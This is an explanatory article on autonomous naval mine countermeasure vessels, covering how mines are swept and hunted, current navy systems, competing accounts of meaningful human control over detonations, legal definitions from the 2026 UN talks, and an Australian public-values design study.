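# Human control and other values in the design of autonomous naval mine countermeasure vessels

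## What do autonomous mine countermeasure vessels do?

Autonomous mine countermeasure vessels are uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles that navies use against sea mines. They search an area of water, identify which objects in it are mines, and destroy those mines or set them off from a safe distance. Crewed ships and divers did this work through most of the twentieth century. Navies call it mine countermeasures (MCM), a term that also covers steering ships around mines that haven't been removed.

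Navies are already replacing crewed minehunters with ships that carry uncrewed systems. *A Brief History of U.S. Naval Mine Warfare in the Persian Gulf* (Wills, 2026) recounts that in June 2025 the US Secretary of the Navy approved the retirement of the last four crewed minehunters in Bahrain. By January 2026, three larger warships carrying uncrewed boats had replaced them. Belgium and the Netherlands are replacing their minehunters with twelve ships of a shared design, the City class, which hunt mines with robots. *UK to buy three mine-hunting motherships* (Bahtic, 2026) reported in November that Britain will buy three mother ships for uncrewed minehunting through a Norwegian programme, with the first due in 2031.

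### Sea mines

A sea mine is an explosive charge that lies in the water until a ship or a person sets it off. Vernon Link, a mine warfare website, sorts mines by their position in the water, whether they move, and what makes them explode. A moored mine floats below the surface on a cable attached to an anchor. A bottom mine (or ground mine) rests on the seabed. A drifting mine moves with the current.

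Mines differ in their triggers as well as their positions. A contact mine explodes when a hull touches it; the spiky ball of old films is a moored contact mine. An influence mine has sensors for a passing ship's magnetic field, its noise and the change in water pressure beneath it. Influence mines on the seabed are harder to detect than moored ones, as the naval engineer Scott Savitz explains in *Clearing Mines in the Strait of Hormuz*, a 2026 interview with RAND, the American research institute where he works. Newer designs are even harder to detect. *Generational Shift*, a 2018 engineering paper by Rigby, McWilliams and Johnson, describes mines with composite casings and several triggers, and mines that can recognise a minesweeper's decoy signals and ignore them.

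Laying mines takes little skill or money. An analyst in PBS's *U.S. says it's clearing Iranian mines* pointed out that a crew can push them off the back of a speedboat. Removing them is slow and must be nearly complete, because a single leftover mine can cripple a large ship. Wills notes that in the 1991 Gulf War two American ships, the cruiser *Princeton* and the amphibious ship *Tripoli*, struck mines after the US Navy and its allies had already swept and hunted for Iraqi mines.

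Mines can deter shipping even where none have been laid, because people only have to believe in the threat. "The number of mines you need to create an effective minefield is zero," Savitz told RAND. In 2025, about a quarter of the world's seaborne trade in crude oil and petroleum products went through the Strait of Hormuz. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Strait of Hormuz* (2026), Iranian threats alone could bring conditions there close to a closure if shipowners judged the crossing not worth the risk. A clearance force therefore has to provide a lane that shipowners will trust, and destroying mines is only part of that work. *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran's Mines From Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026) reports that American forces announced in August 2026 that they had provided such a lane at Hormuz.

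### Sweeping and hunting

There are two ways to clear mines, and people outside the trade mix them up constantly.

Minesweeping deals with mines without first locating each one. In mechanical sweeping, the older form, a ship drags a wire with cutters through the water to sever the mooring cables, and the mines float to the surface, where a crew can destroy them. In influence sweeping, a craft tows equipment that imitates a ship, so that the mines go off under the decoy. The U.S. Navy's official fact file, *Mine Countermeasures Unmanned Surface Vehicle (MCM USV)* (2025), lists a noise generator and a magnetic cable as the sweeping gear on its uncrewed boat. People choose the area, the kind of ship to imitate and the number of passes, but they don't select individual mines as targets, because each mine goes off when its own trigger responds to the decoy. Mines that don't respond are left in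 place. The Navy lists magnetic, acoustic and combined magnetic-acoustic mines for its system, but not pressure mines.

Minehunting means searching for mines one at a time, with sonar or cameras, and then disposing of each. It works against any mine that can be found, whatever its trigger. It involves far more judgement than sweeping, spread over five steps, and people and machines divide the work differently at each step.

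The first step is detection. A sonar sends out pulses of sound and records the echoes. The American boat tows a body, the AN/AQS-20C, which carries side-looking sonars, a forward-looking sonar, and a gap-filler sonar for the strip that the side-looking sonars cover badly. The vessel runs its search pattern by itself, typically going back and forth in parallel lines. A person has planned the pattern beforehand, including the area, the spacing between lines, and the height above the seabed. The search produces a set of contacts, which are echoes that stand out from the background.

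The next step is to classify the contacts, separating those that resemble a mine in size and shape from those that plainly do not. Automatic target recognition software, which detects and classifies mine-like contacts in sonar or camera data, now does much of this sorting. In a trial that the shipbuilder HII and the electronics company Thales announced in November 2026, an underwater vehicle searched on its own, and recognition software then processed sonar images of each object from several angles. The company press release in Seapower Magazine, *HII and Thales Successfully Demonstrate Expeditionary PathMaster's Autonomous End-to-End MCM* (2026), describes the software as "enabling operators to classify" the objects, so operators made the classifications based on what the software proposed.

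A mine-like contact may be a rock, an oil drum or a lost anchor. Identifying it means establishing whether it is a mine, and preferably which type, which usually requires an image. The American towed body carries an optical device for bottom mines, and an operator studies the three-dimensional image after the run, in what the U.S. Navy calls post-mission analysis. HII and Thales instead sent a remotely operated vehicle back to each object for a close look.

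The last step is neutralisation, which means destroying or disabling the mine, usually with an explosive charge. A vehicle first has to find the object again, which can be difficult when hours have passed since the sonar pass and the first vehicle's estimate of its own position was slightly off. The US Navy's planned disposal weapon, Barracuda, is meant to find the object again by itself, but the destruction that follows is "operator-directed". DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)*, the Pentagon test office's report for fiscal 2025, lists Barracuda as still in development, so for now the American package relies on a neutraliser that a helicopter crew deploys. HII and Thales describe their own last step as providing "the means to engage and neutralize" a mine, which could refer to either a rehearsal or a real explosion.

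Divers still take part in this step too. In 2018, Rigby and colleagues expected navies to keep them for objects the robots could not handle. US Navy divers worked alongside underwater drones at Hormuz in 2026, according to *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen N R, 2026).

The last step is to check, with a camera or sonar, whether the charge destroyed the mine or only moved it along the seabed. This step may also include another survey for mines that the first one missed. Machines collect these data, but a commander decides whether ships may use the lane.

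### The parts of a system

Mine countermeasure ships used to be built to survive inside the minefield. According to Rigby and colleagues, this required a hull of wood, fibreglass or non-magnetic steel, very quiet machinery, and enough toughness to withstand a nearby explosion. These requirements were expensive and kept the ships small, at around 60 metres long for most of a century. A ship that can stay outside the minefield and send robots in avoids most of these requirements but needs room for the robots. A City-class ship, for example, is nearly 83 metres long and displaces 2,800 tonnes.

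The mother ship therefore mainly carries, launches, recovers and controls the autonomous vessels. A shore station can replace it when the mines are close to land. HII and Thales ran their trial from a portable operations centre, and the American boat can also work from a shore site or from a ship not built for mine warfare.

An uncrewed surface boat usually operates between the mother ship and the mines. The US Navy's is about 12 metres long, with a diesel engine, radar, cameras and an aluminium hull. It began as a minesweeping craft, but the Navy adapted it to carry different payloads, so it can tow the decoy gear on one mission and the minehunting sonar on another. As of July 2025 the Navy had nine of these boats, eighteen more under contract and a target of 48. The first two ships to deploy with them, *Canberra* and *Santa Barbara*, took them aboard in March 2025. Both are littoral combat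 ships, which are fast warships for coastal waters. Helicopters carry equipment the boat does not yet have, namely the neutraliser and a laser that searches for mines from the air.

The Belgian-Dutch design puts more of the work under water. Its surface boat, the Inspector 125, brings the other robots to the minefield and relays their communications. The system searches with a towed sonar and with the A18-M, an untethered autonomous underwater vehicle that carries its own sonar. A second underwater vehicle, the Seascan, inspects and identifies contacts, and a third, the K-STER C, disposes of mines. The system also includes separate sweeping gear. The first ship, *Oostende*, entered Belgian service in November 2025. The first complete set of robots arrived some months later, by March 2026, and the two navies went on to testing and familiarisation.

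A surface boat extends the reach of underwater search vehicles by carrying them to the area they will search. Rigby and colleagues found that most such vehicles in 2018 had a top speed of 6 knots and an endurance of about ten hours, which limited them to 60 nautical miles at most. The minefield in their analysis was 50 nautical miles deep, so a vehicle launched from a ship outside it could not cross the field and return, even without searching on the way. Carrying the vehicles by boat solves this problem, but losing the boat can mean losing everything aboard. Endurance has improved since then. HII describes the REMUS 620, the search vehicle in its trial with Thales, as a vehicle for missions of several days.

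Other arrangements are appearing quickly. Schuler (2026), in *Royal Navy Deploys New Mine-Hunting Drone as 15-Nation Hormuz Coalition Takes Shape*, reports that the Royal Navy sent a new underwater disposal system to sea aboard a support ship, *Lyme Bay*, in the first half of 2026. In October the US Navy named three companies winners of a prize challenge for systems that destroy mines from a safe distance. Ceder (2026), in *Navy selects 3 companies to develop mine countermeasure technology*, quotes a programme manager as saying that going from open call to tests on the water, contract options and first operational planning had taken less than four months.

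### Degrees of autonomy

Under remote control, a person steers the vessel or operates its tools from moment to moment. Under supervised autonomy, the vessel carries out a task itself while a person oversees it and either must approve certain steps or can stop them. Under full autonomy, the vessel completes the task, including any detonation, without a person approving any step.

These labels fit single steps better than whole vessels. The US Navy's term for its boat, "semi-autonomous", is fair because the boat can follow a course by itself and Barracuda is supposed to find the object again by itself, but an operator orders the explosion. HII and Thales call their demonstration autonomous from end to end, but operators classified the contacts, and the last vehicle in the chain was a remotely operated vehicle. In product announcements, "autonomous" often refers to the search. None of the systems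 described here routinely blows something up without a human decision.

Radio hardly penetrates the sea, so an underwater vehicle that is nominally supervised can spend much of its mission out of contact and acting alone. This matters little for a vehicle that only takes sonar pictures, which someone can look at later, but a great deal for one carrying an explosive charge. This is why Rigby and colleagues counted positive human control over disposal among the obstacles to working from beyond the horizon. Such control requires building a secure link that reaches that far, with enough capacity to carry the sonar or identification data an operator would need.

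### Two kinds of error

A minehunting system can mistake a harmless object for a mine, which is a false alarm, or miss a real mine and leave it in the water. Recognition software scores each contact and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more mines but also gives operators more false alarms from objects such as rocks. Better sensors and software can reduce both errors, but with a given sensor and software, adjusting the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other.

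Suppose a lane contains 10 mines and 1,000 other objects of roughly the right size, and the software flags 90 percent of the mines and 5 percent of the other objects. The operators receive 59 contacts, 50 of which are not mines, and one mine remains in the lane unflagged. Later steps can also miss mines. If detection, classification and identification each correctly pass on 95 percent of the mines that reach them, only about 86 percent reach neutralisation.

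False alarms and missed mines harm different people. False alarms mostly burden the navy, which loses operators' hours, vehicle trips and, if nobody catches the mistake in time, an explosive charge. Shipowners also lose time, because every false contact keeps the lane closed a little longer. If the charge goes off, it also damages the object, which may be a pipeline or a historic wreck, and harms any marine animals close by. A missed mine endangers the crew of a later ship, quite possibly civilians, who had no say in where the threshold was set. Designers of clearance ships expect the search to miss some mines, which is why Rigby and colleagues wanted extra shock protection even for a mother ship that only follows its robots down a cleared channel.

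Missed mines are also harder to discover than false alarms. A close-up camera image usually exposes a false alarm, but a missed mine produces no contact, image or request for permission, so an operator will not find it even by carefully reviewing every proposed detonation.

In 2023 researchers asked 1,980 Australians to design an "autonomous minesweeping submarine" on a limited budget. In naval terms the submarine is a minehunter, not a minesweeper, because it detects and detonates individual mines. It can miss mines or mistake a wreck for one, whereas a minesweeper can only miss them, since it never singles out an object to attack. The submarine's default design is also more autonomous than the American boat or the HII and Thales system, because it detonates targets without human approval once it reaches 99 percent confidence.

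## What counts as meaningful human control over clearing mines?

When an autonomous submarine detonates objects that it is 99 percent confident are mines, people have chosen that threshold, drawn the search area and launched the vessel, but nobody decides whether to detonate each particular object. Theorists disagree about whether meaningful human control requires a person to make that decision.

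Meaningful human control roughly means that people's reasons shape what a system does and that someone can properly answer for the result. The phrase comes from Article 36, a British campaign group that shares its name with the treaty article requiring states to review new weapons. From 2013 the group published reports calling for a legal requirement of meaningful human control over individual attacks. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the group with putting human control at the centre of the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

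Diplomats adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" in Geneva, where the members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) run a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Amoroso and Tamburrini think its vagueness helped, because governments that couldn't agree on what makes a weapon autonomous could still agree that people ought to control it. In 2019 the CCW's members endorsed the principle that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use lethal force, but went no further. The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

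"Meaningful human control" is too vague a phrase for an engineer to build to, so it helps to test each account of it on one case. Suppose planners at a shore station mark out a search area, set the confidence threshold at 99 percent, and launch an underwater vehicle that carries an explosive charge. Two hours later, out of communication range, the vehicle finds a mine-like contact. Its software scores the contact just above the threshold, and the vehicle detonates the charge. Nobody ashore has seen the object or knows yet that the vehicle found it.

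Even if the object really was a mine, the correct outcome doesn't show that anyone was in control.

### Approving each detonation

Article 36 proposed a fairly simple test for meaningful human control in 2013, which the legal scholar Lena Trabucco summarises in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Under this test, the people responsible for an attack need adequate information about the target area, the likely effects, and why the system proposed that object as a target. A human operator must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assessed the information and carried out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

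The vehicle does not meet the requirements for meaningful human control. The planners took a positive action when they launched it, but nobody took one to start this explosion, and nobody knew why the software had picked this object. The navy could still hold a planner accountable, but that would satisfy only one of the three requirements.

Amoroso and Tamburrini's reason for insisting on a person at that moment is that software makes different mistakes from people. Researchers testing image recognition systems have got them to take a school bus for an ostrich and a turtle for a rifle, which no soldier would do. So even if a recognition system beats human operators overall, it will get some objects wrong that a person glancing at the picture would have got right. Amoroso and Tamburrini call the person in this role a "fail-safe actor".

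Trabucco is unconvinced by the test, arguing that the first requirement adds little because the law of armed conflict already requires attackers to inform themselves about a target. Accountability comes after the event and doesn't change how the system behaves. Requiring a positive action for every attack also gives up the advantage of autonomy, which is that a machine can act where human thinking is slow or error-prone.

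That last objection is weaker for mines than for missiles, because a missile defence system has seconds to act, while a bottom mine will usually still be there the next day. Underwater vehicles need autonomy because they lack a communications link, and they can often deal with that by marking the contact and coming back for permission, though this takes longer. Her point about accountability is also too hasty, because a planner who expects to answer for a destroyed cable will probably set the threshold more carefully.

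A more damaging problem is that an operator can approve a proposal without properly assessing it. Albrecht, Braun and colleagues, in *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*, compare a bad approval process to someone pressing a button every time a light comes on. If the operator lacks the expertise or time to assess the proposal, pressing the button doesn't improve the decision or make the operator responsible for the harm. Even experts tend to trust an automated recommendation over their own better judgement, which psychologists call automation bias. Trabucco points out that an operator may also respond differently to "95 percent likely to be an enemy" than to "5 percent likely not to be", although the two are the same estimate.

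So an approval rule guarantees that a person acts, but not that they understand what they are approving. A minehunter's operator can exercise judgement when given a sharp camera image of the object, but mostly can't when given only a coordinate and a score of 99.3 percent.

### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an account of meaningful human control that does not require anyone to press a button. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, restates its two conditions. Tracking requires the system to act in line with the relevant human reasons and intentions. Tracing requires at least one human who can exert control over the system and is morally responsible for what it does. In the original theory, that person must also understand what the system can do, and may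 be a designer or a user.

One way to check tracking is to change the reasons and ask whether the vehicle would have behaved differently. The planners want mines destroyed, but they also want divers alive and seabed cables intact. A 99 percent threshold makes the vehicle respond only to whether the object is a mine. If a diver were next to the same mine, the score could stay just as high, and the vehicle would still detonate. So a vehicle with nothing but a threshold fails the tracking condition, even when a run turns out well.

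Designers can improve on this by giving the vehicle a chart of cables and wrecks near which it may not detonate, a check for movement in the water, and a time limit after which its permission lapses. Each addition makes the vehicle respond to one more of the reasons people have. But designers can't make it respond to reasons that arise after launch, such as a ceasefire, a fishing boat drifting into the area, or an intelligence officer's wish to recover the mine whole. Its instructions are more likely to be out of date the longer it stays out of contact.

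Tracing depends on who knew what. A planner who has seen how the recognition software performs on this type of seabed, and chose the threshold with that in mind, can answer for the explosion. But a navy could have nobody who fits that description. If the contractor's engineers understand the software but know nothing about the mission, and the planner understands the mission but takes the 99 percent on trust, the tracing condition fails even though many people took part.

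In Amoroso and Tamburrini's account, if someone dies, the commander pleads a perceptual error that nobody could have foreseen, and the programmers, the manufacturer and the officials who reviewed the weapon each plead a limited role. Criminal law generally requires intent or knowledge, so there may be nobody to convict. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that having the state pay for all damage wouldn't solve this problem, because compensation and punishment serve different purposes.

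On this account, a vehicle can therefore be under meaningful human control while out of contact, provided that the navy did enough before launch. The account's weakness is that nobody has defined how much is enough. Calvert concedes that the philosophical concept doesn't yet give explicit guidance for safety-critical systems. Researchers on automated driving have gone furthest, with a method that scores how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. A mine-clearing vehicle would need its own version. Someone would have to decide which reasons to include, and a marine biologist would choose different ones from a shipping company.

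### Five levels of control

Amoroso and Tamburrini reject the search for one formula that fits all weapons. They adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, running from most human control to least:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets, and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks targets, while a person supervises and can stop it.
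5. Software selects and attacks targets according to goals that people set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

By default every weapon would have to operate at level 1 or 2. States could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses, written as if-then rules. The "if" part covers the mission and its targets, where it takes place, and how the weapon works. Under one example rule, which comes close to minehunting, level 4 is acceptable if a system has a purely defensive function against objects and operates in a sufficiently structured setting.

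For a minehunting vehicle, some of these factors support less human control and others support more. Its targets are uninhabited, and a sea lane closed to traffic is fairly orderly compared with a city. Amoroso and Tamburrini themselves mention the high seas as a place where civilians may be absent. But the vehicle may loiter for hours as it searches and use machine learning to recognise mines, and they treat both as reasons for more human control. The mission may be defensive, as when the vehicle clears a lane for tankers, or part of an attack, as when it clears a beach approach for a landing force.

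Level 4 needs a supervisor who can stop the attack, and the supervisor in the example can't because there is no link to the vehicle. The vehicle is therefore still at level 5, which Amoroso and Tamburrini consider incompatible with meaningful human control. They allow for cases where people confine a weapon so tightly in space and time that the choice of target is really theirs, but a search area usually isn't that tight. Their comparison is Brimstone, a British missile that can search for targets inside a "kill box" drawn by its operator. The operator must believe that there are valid targets in the box, but the missile picks which object to hit, so Amoroso and Tamburrini find a step missing in the chain of decisions. The Royal Air Force had the same concern in practice. An earlier Brimstone that could only work autonomously didn't fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the air force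 had it modified to let a person choose the target with a laser.

The verdict changes if a person selects the target beforehand. Suppose a first vehicle surveyed the lane in the morning, and an operator studied its images, picked out this contact and ordered its destruction. A second vehicle then swims to the position, loses its link, finds the object again and detonates. As in the original example, the vehicle is out of contact when it detonates, but it now resembles a homing munition locked onto a target that a person selected, which Amoroso and Tamburrini place at level 1.

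The most useful point in the paper's model for a navy is that human control over a detonation doesn't require a live link at that moment if a person has already chosen the object. The second vehicle must still find the same object, and a position error of a few metres on a cluttered seabed could lead it to the wrong one. Barracuda, the planned American disposal weapon, is meant to work this way, so it wouldn't need a live link at detonation but could go to the wrong object.

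### Control before launch

Trabucco begins her essay with an invented drone strike. The drone requests permission to attack a vehicle. The operator is still deliberating when, with one second left to strike, the drone fires and kills six noncombatants. Commentators would ask whether the operator had meaningful control. She thinks they should also ask about the people who built a drone that fires when it gets no reply, and about the planner who authorised it to strike in that area.

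She divides a weapon's life into design and development, operational planning, and tactical engagement, and finds human judgement in all three. Australia's "system of control", which it has presented to the UN expert group, similarly counts design, testing, training and mission planning as forms of control, alongside whatever an operator does during an attack. The Netherlands has argued for a "wider loop", in which commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan the attack.

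On this view, the vehicle in the example might be under human control. Engineers decided what it may treat as a mine, testers measured its errors, and planners chose the lane, the hours and the threshold. A commander judged the whole arrangement sound enough to launch the vehicle. Navies already accept similar control over air strikes. A pilot who bombs a fixed building through cloud at night never sees the target and relies on coordinates, legal checks and damage estimates that other people prepared.

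In the pilot's case the planners chose the building, whereas in the minehunting case they chose a patch of seabed. Amoroso and Tamburrini object to the Dutch position on these grounds, arguing that planning gives people control over targets they already know about, but much less over targets that a weapon discovers by itself. Their objection is strongest on a busy battlefield, where circumstances change quickly. A commander can claim control over a result only if the real situation resembles the one the commander expected, which is much more likely in a closed sea lane surveyed yesterday than in a harbour full of small boats.

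Albrecht and colleagues are stricter. They hold that human control isn't meaningful if people control only when and how to use a system, because nobody then controls the individual decisions it makes after deployment. Underwater, they argue, an operator can't be expected to supervise every decision, since radio is ruled out, cables have limited range and acoustic signals arrive late. They still consider such vehicles acceptable where the ethical stakes are lower and a developer can show that the risk is small, with testing and strict governance taking the place of that supervision. Where responsibility is non-negotiable, they recommend systems that assist a human decision-maker.

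The life-cycle view seems right that human control depends on preparation, since an out-of-contact vehicle is only as controlled as the preparation behind it. But the view seems incomplete as a test, because every weapon has had designers and planners, and if their involvement were sufficient, every weapon would pass. Trabucco doesn't claim that the stages add up to meaningful control. Tracking and tracing supply the missing standard. They require that the preparation made the vehicle responsive to the reasons that matter, and that someone understands the vehicle well enough to answer for it. By that standard, a tested vehicle in a small closed lane, barred from charted cables and wrecks, has a decent claim to be under human control, while one launched into a wide area with only a threshold does not.

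### Is the vessel a weapon?

All of these theories came from debates about weapons, but a navy might argue that a mine-clearing vessel is safety equipment, closer to a bomb disposal robot than to a torpedo. Whether the vessel counts as a weapon depends on the definition, and the classification has legal consequences.

The Australian defence department's definition of a weapon includes devices intended to damage or destroy objects in war, as well as those intended to injure people, so it covers a vehicle with an explosive charge. A vehicle that carries only sonar is harder to classify because it damages nothing itself but may belong to a larger system that does.

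For Australia, this triggers a duty under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires member states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a weapon. Each state conducts its own reviews. Amoroso and Tamburrini see this as the weak point, because states can apply different criteria and one state can change its criteria from year to year. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

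The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, sets American policy on autonomy. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The vehicle in the example fits this definition. An influence mine would too, since it selects its target without an operator, but the directive excludes mines. It also excludes unarmed platforms, which presumably include a vehicle carrying only sonar.

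The position is different if the vehicle carries an explosive charge. The directive has an exception for autonomous attacks on objects, but the 2012 version, as quoted by Amoroso and Tamburrini, limits it to "non-lethal, non-kinetic force", such as electronic jamming, and blowing up a mine is kinetic. A second exception covers supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or overwhelming attacks, but a vehicle without a link has no supervisor. If the Pentagon treats the vehicle as a weapon system, a version that chose and destroyed its own targets out of contact would therefore need special approval from senior officials, while a version in which an operator selects each mine would not.

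The Pentagon's terms remain in dispute. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, July 2026) argues for updating them rather than overhauling them. Other countries have defined autonomy differently. British military doctrine, as Amoroso and Tamburrini described it in 2021, reserved "autonomous" for systems that understand higher-level intent. No minehunter does that, so a British official could have called the vehicle in the example automated rather than autonomous and avoided the discussion.

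### The 2026 UN talks

In September 2026 the UN expert group adopted its own definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems. The lawyer Aurel Sari examines it in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The definition describes a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life", without intervention by its operator. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries agreed to the text.

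The reference to loss of life makes a minehunter hard to classify, and its history shows that the negotiators had seen the problem. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records an objection to the word "lethal" in the 2025 talks, on the grounds that lethality is an effect of using a weapon and that autonomous weapons can also destroy objects. The chair kept the word but added a sentence to limit its effect. The December 2025 draft, published as the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), still stated that a system isn't excluded from the definition just because someone can use it merely to damage or destroy objects. The September wording instead puts loss of life into the definition itself.

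The definition could cover only weapons whose way of attacking a target kills people, which would exclude a vessel built to attack mines. It could also cover any system that could kill someone, which would include the vessel, since a charge that breaks open a mine can kill a diver. The first reading seems more natural, because killing people is not part of how the vessel deals with a mine. But the definition refers to what a system is "capable of", so a vehicle whose operators could also direct it at a crewed submarine would be hard to exclude.

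Sari notices another consequence of that word. The components of a weapon system may be spread across a network, and any sensor that can supply data to the targeting process might count as part of the system and then need a legal review. Minehunting relies on such a network, with separate search vehicles, recognition software and disposal vehicles. If the definition covers mine clearance, it could also include the unarmed search vehicle.

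The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to preserve the definition. In a working paper for the same session, the ICRC (2026) also proposes to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly, and to limit the targets of any others to objects that are military "by nature". An enemy mine qualifies, but a telephone cable or a sunken ferry doesn't. The proposal would not rule out autonomous mine clearance, at least as long as the vehicle identifies its targets correctly.

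None of this is binding. At the CCW's review conference in November 2026, a majority of governments wanted to negotiate a treaty, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. But the CCW works by consensus, and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and others prevented negotiations. Instead, the expert group has 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it will be binding. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), written from the perspective of the treaty's supporters, reports that at about two in the morning on the last night the draft still included the verb "negotiate" and a mention of prohibitions and restrictions, but that both had been removed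 by half past three.

Even the September text may not require much control. Turkey stated in a United Nations transcript that it understands the references to control and human judgement to create no new legal standard and not to require constant direct human control. No international rule on autonomy therefore plainly forbids a navy from fielding the vehicle in the example. General law still applies, including the duties to distinguish military from civilian objects and to take precautions, as do national reviews.

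### Does it matter less when the target is an object?

There is a good argument for treating minehunters more leniently than other autonomous weapons. Much of the moral worry concerns machines that kill people without any human having decided that those people should die. Amoroso and Tamburrini respond to this worry by giving humans the role of "moral agency enactors", who make sure that such decisions trace back to a person. But a mine is not wronged when software destroys it, and leaving it in place may kill a ship's crew.

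People who otherwise want strict control accept a version of this. Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow the most generous exceptions for defensive systems aimed at objects. The ICRC's proposal, as they describe it, would ban all autonomous weapons aimed at people, but ban those aimed at objects only if they are unpredictable by design. Trabucco adds that the risk to civilians is lower in most of the sea than in a city.

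"The target is an object" describes what the navy meant to hit, which may not be what the charge goes off next to. Even if the software's estimates are accurate, a 99 percent threshold allows up to one wrong target in every hundred detonations. The threshold also doesn't protect anything close to a real mine.

A navy may have divers and drones working in the same waters, as at Hormuz. A drone can identify a mine correctly and still harm a diver by detonating it while the diver is nearby, because water carries a blast much further than air does. A fisherman diving where he shouldn't be is in the same danger, and the navy won't know when he plans to dive.

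A long, thin undersea cable doesn't look much like a mine, but a mine can come to rest against one, and detonating it there could damage the cable even if the mine was correctly identified. The cable may belong to a company in a neutral country and may carry power or most of an island's internet traffic, so the people harmed may be hundreds of kilometres away.

Wrecks are probably the most likely false targets of the three, because they shed boilers, drums and other rounded metal objects across the seabed. Some wrecks are war graves, and others still hold fuel oil or live ammunition, which a charge could release or set off. Nobody can undo the damage, and leaving a wreck alone for another day would do no harm, unlike missing a mine.

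These examples limit the argument from objects, though they don't show that every detonation needs live approval. For Amoroso and Tamburrini, an inanimate target can reduce the requirement from choosing each target to supervising with a veto, but can't remove it. A navy that can't keep even a veto, because the signal can't get through the water, has to apply human judgement earlier. It can have an operator choose each contact from the images of a previous run, forbid detonation near charted cables and wrecks, and get its own divers out of the water before launch. Uncharted wrecks and unexpected divers remain a danger, and for those the vehicle needs either a person checking the images or an instruction to leave the object alone.

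## Which design features did the public choose, and why?

Most of the 1,980 Australians who designed a mine-clearing submarine in 2023 wanted some human involvement, but few wanted a person to approve every detonation. More than nine in ten let the vessel destroy an object by itself once it rated the object 99 percent likely to be a mine. They were also more likely to improve its sonar, or to build it from more Australian and allied parts, than to increase human control.

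Boshuijzen-van Burken, de Vries and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous military systems beyond human control*, conclude that focusing on human control can overlook the public's other concerns: whether the system is reliable, whether anyone can check what it did, and whether it returns. Their conclusion depends heavily on the options they offered the public, which came from an earlier stage of the project.

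### Value sensitive design

The project follows value sensitive design, a method that brings the values of those affected into technical design from the start. The American researchers Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn began developing it in the 1990s. They define a value as anything people consider important in life, so protecting dolphins and saving money both count. Designers work out whose values matter and where these conflict, ask or observe the people concerned, and examine how the technology helps or hinders what those people care about. They repeat these steps because a new design can affect new people.

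Engineers build values into a machine whether or not they mean to. When they set how confident a minehunter must be before it treats an object as a mine, they are weighing the preservation of wrecks against the safety of crews on later ships. Fitting fewer batteries saves money but makes the navy more likely to lose the vessel. In value sensitive design, engineers make such choices openly, after hearing from people who will be affected by the machine but may never operate it.

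Christine Boshuijzen-van Burken, who runs the Australian project, illustrated this with electric cars in an article by her university, UNSW (2023). A nearly silent car is pleasant for the driver but dangerous for a blind pedestrian, so some countries now require electric cars to make a noise. Designers could have avoided the problem by considering pedestrians from the start.

Designers who use the method collect people's views, but it doesn't specify which views to act on when they conflict. Critics worry that a majority could therefore get a design that seriously harms a minority. For example, even if most Australians wanted the cheapest possible minehunter, that wouldn't justify blowing up one town's water pipe.

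### The workshop

When choosing the options, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Spruit and colleagues distinguished people involved in decisions about military technology, such as politicians and manufacturers, from people affected by it, such as soldiers, Australian residents and the citizens of hostile countries. They meant to give priority to those affected (*Value Sensitive Design Meets Participatory Value Evaluation for Autonomous Systems in Defence*, 2023).

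The researchers had to work with whoever accepted their invitations. They invited 18 people to interviews and held seven, then invited 46 to a workshop, where 17 took part, including five engineers, four lawyers and three ethicists. They left out people outside Australia and serving members of the Australian Defence Force, because their funding would have run out before they got ethics approval to include them. Former military experts took part, but nobody who currently clears mines for the Australian navy did.

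The two-hour workshop took place online. Participants named themselves after fruits or animals and typed their ideas onto sticky notes on a shared digital whiteboard. The researchers hoped anonymity would stop senior or talkative people from dominating.

Participants first listed threats to Australia, often mentioning climate change, armed conflict and economic instability. They then proposed autonomous systems that could help, named 51 values that might matter for such systems, and matched values to particular machines. They mostly worked on a drone that plants trees, a drone that drops bombs, and a mine countermeasure vessel.

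For the mine vessel, members of the public valued reliability, accuracy, safety, transparency, cost, and the protection of marine life and non-combatants. They wanted a human in the loop, a person who takes part in the vessel's decisions, along with a dedicated authority and clear communication with the operator. They also asked for a register of risks, thorough testing, and "heaps of sensors", partly so that one sensor could back up another. They wanted the vessel to destroy its valuable data if it got lost, and its software to always comply with the law of armed conflict and the principles of just war.

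An engineer could start work straight away on some of these requirements, such as erasing the data. Complying with the law of armed conflict is much vaguer, because the law calls for judgements that are hard to write as software.

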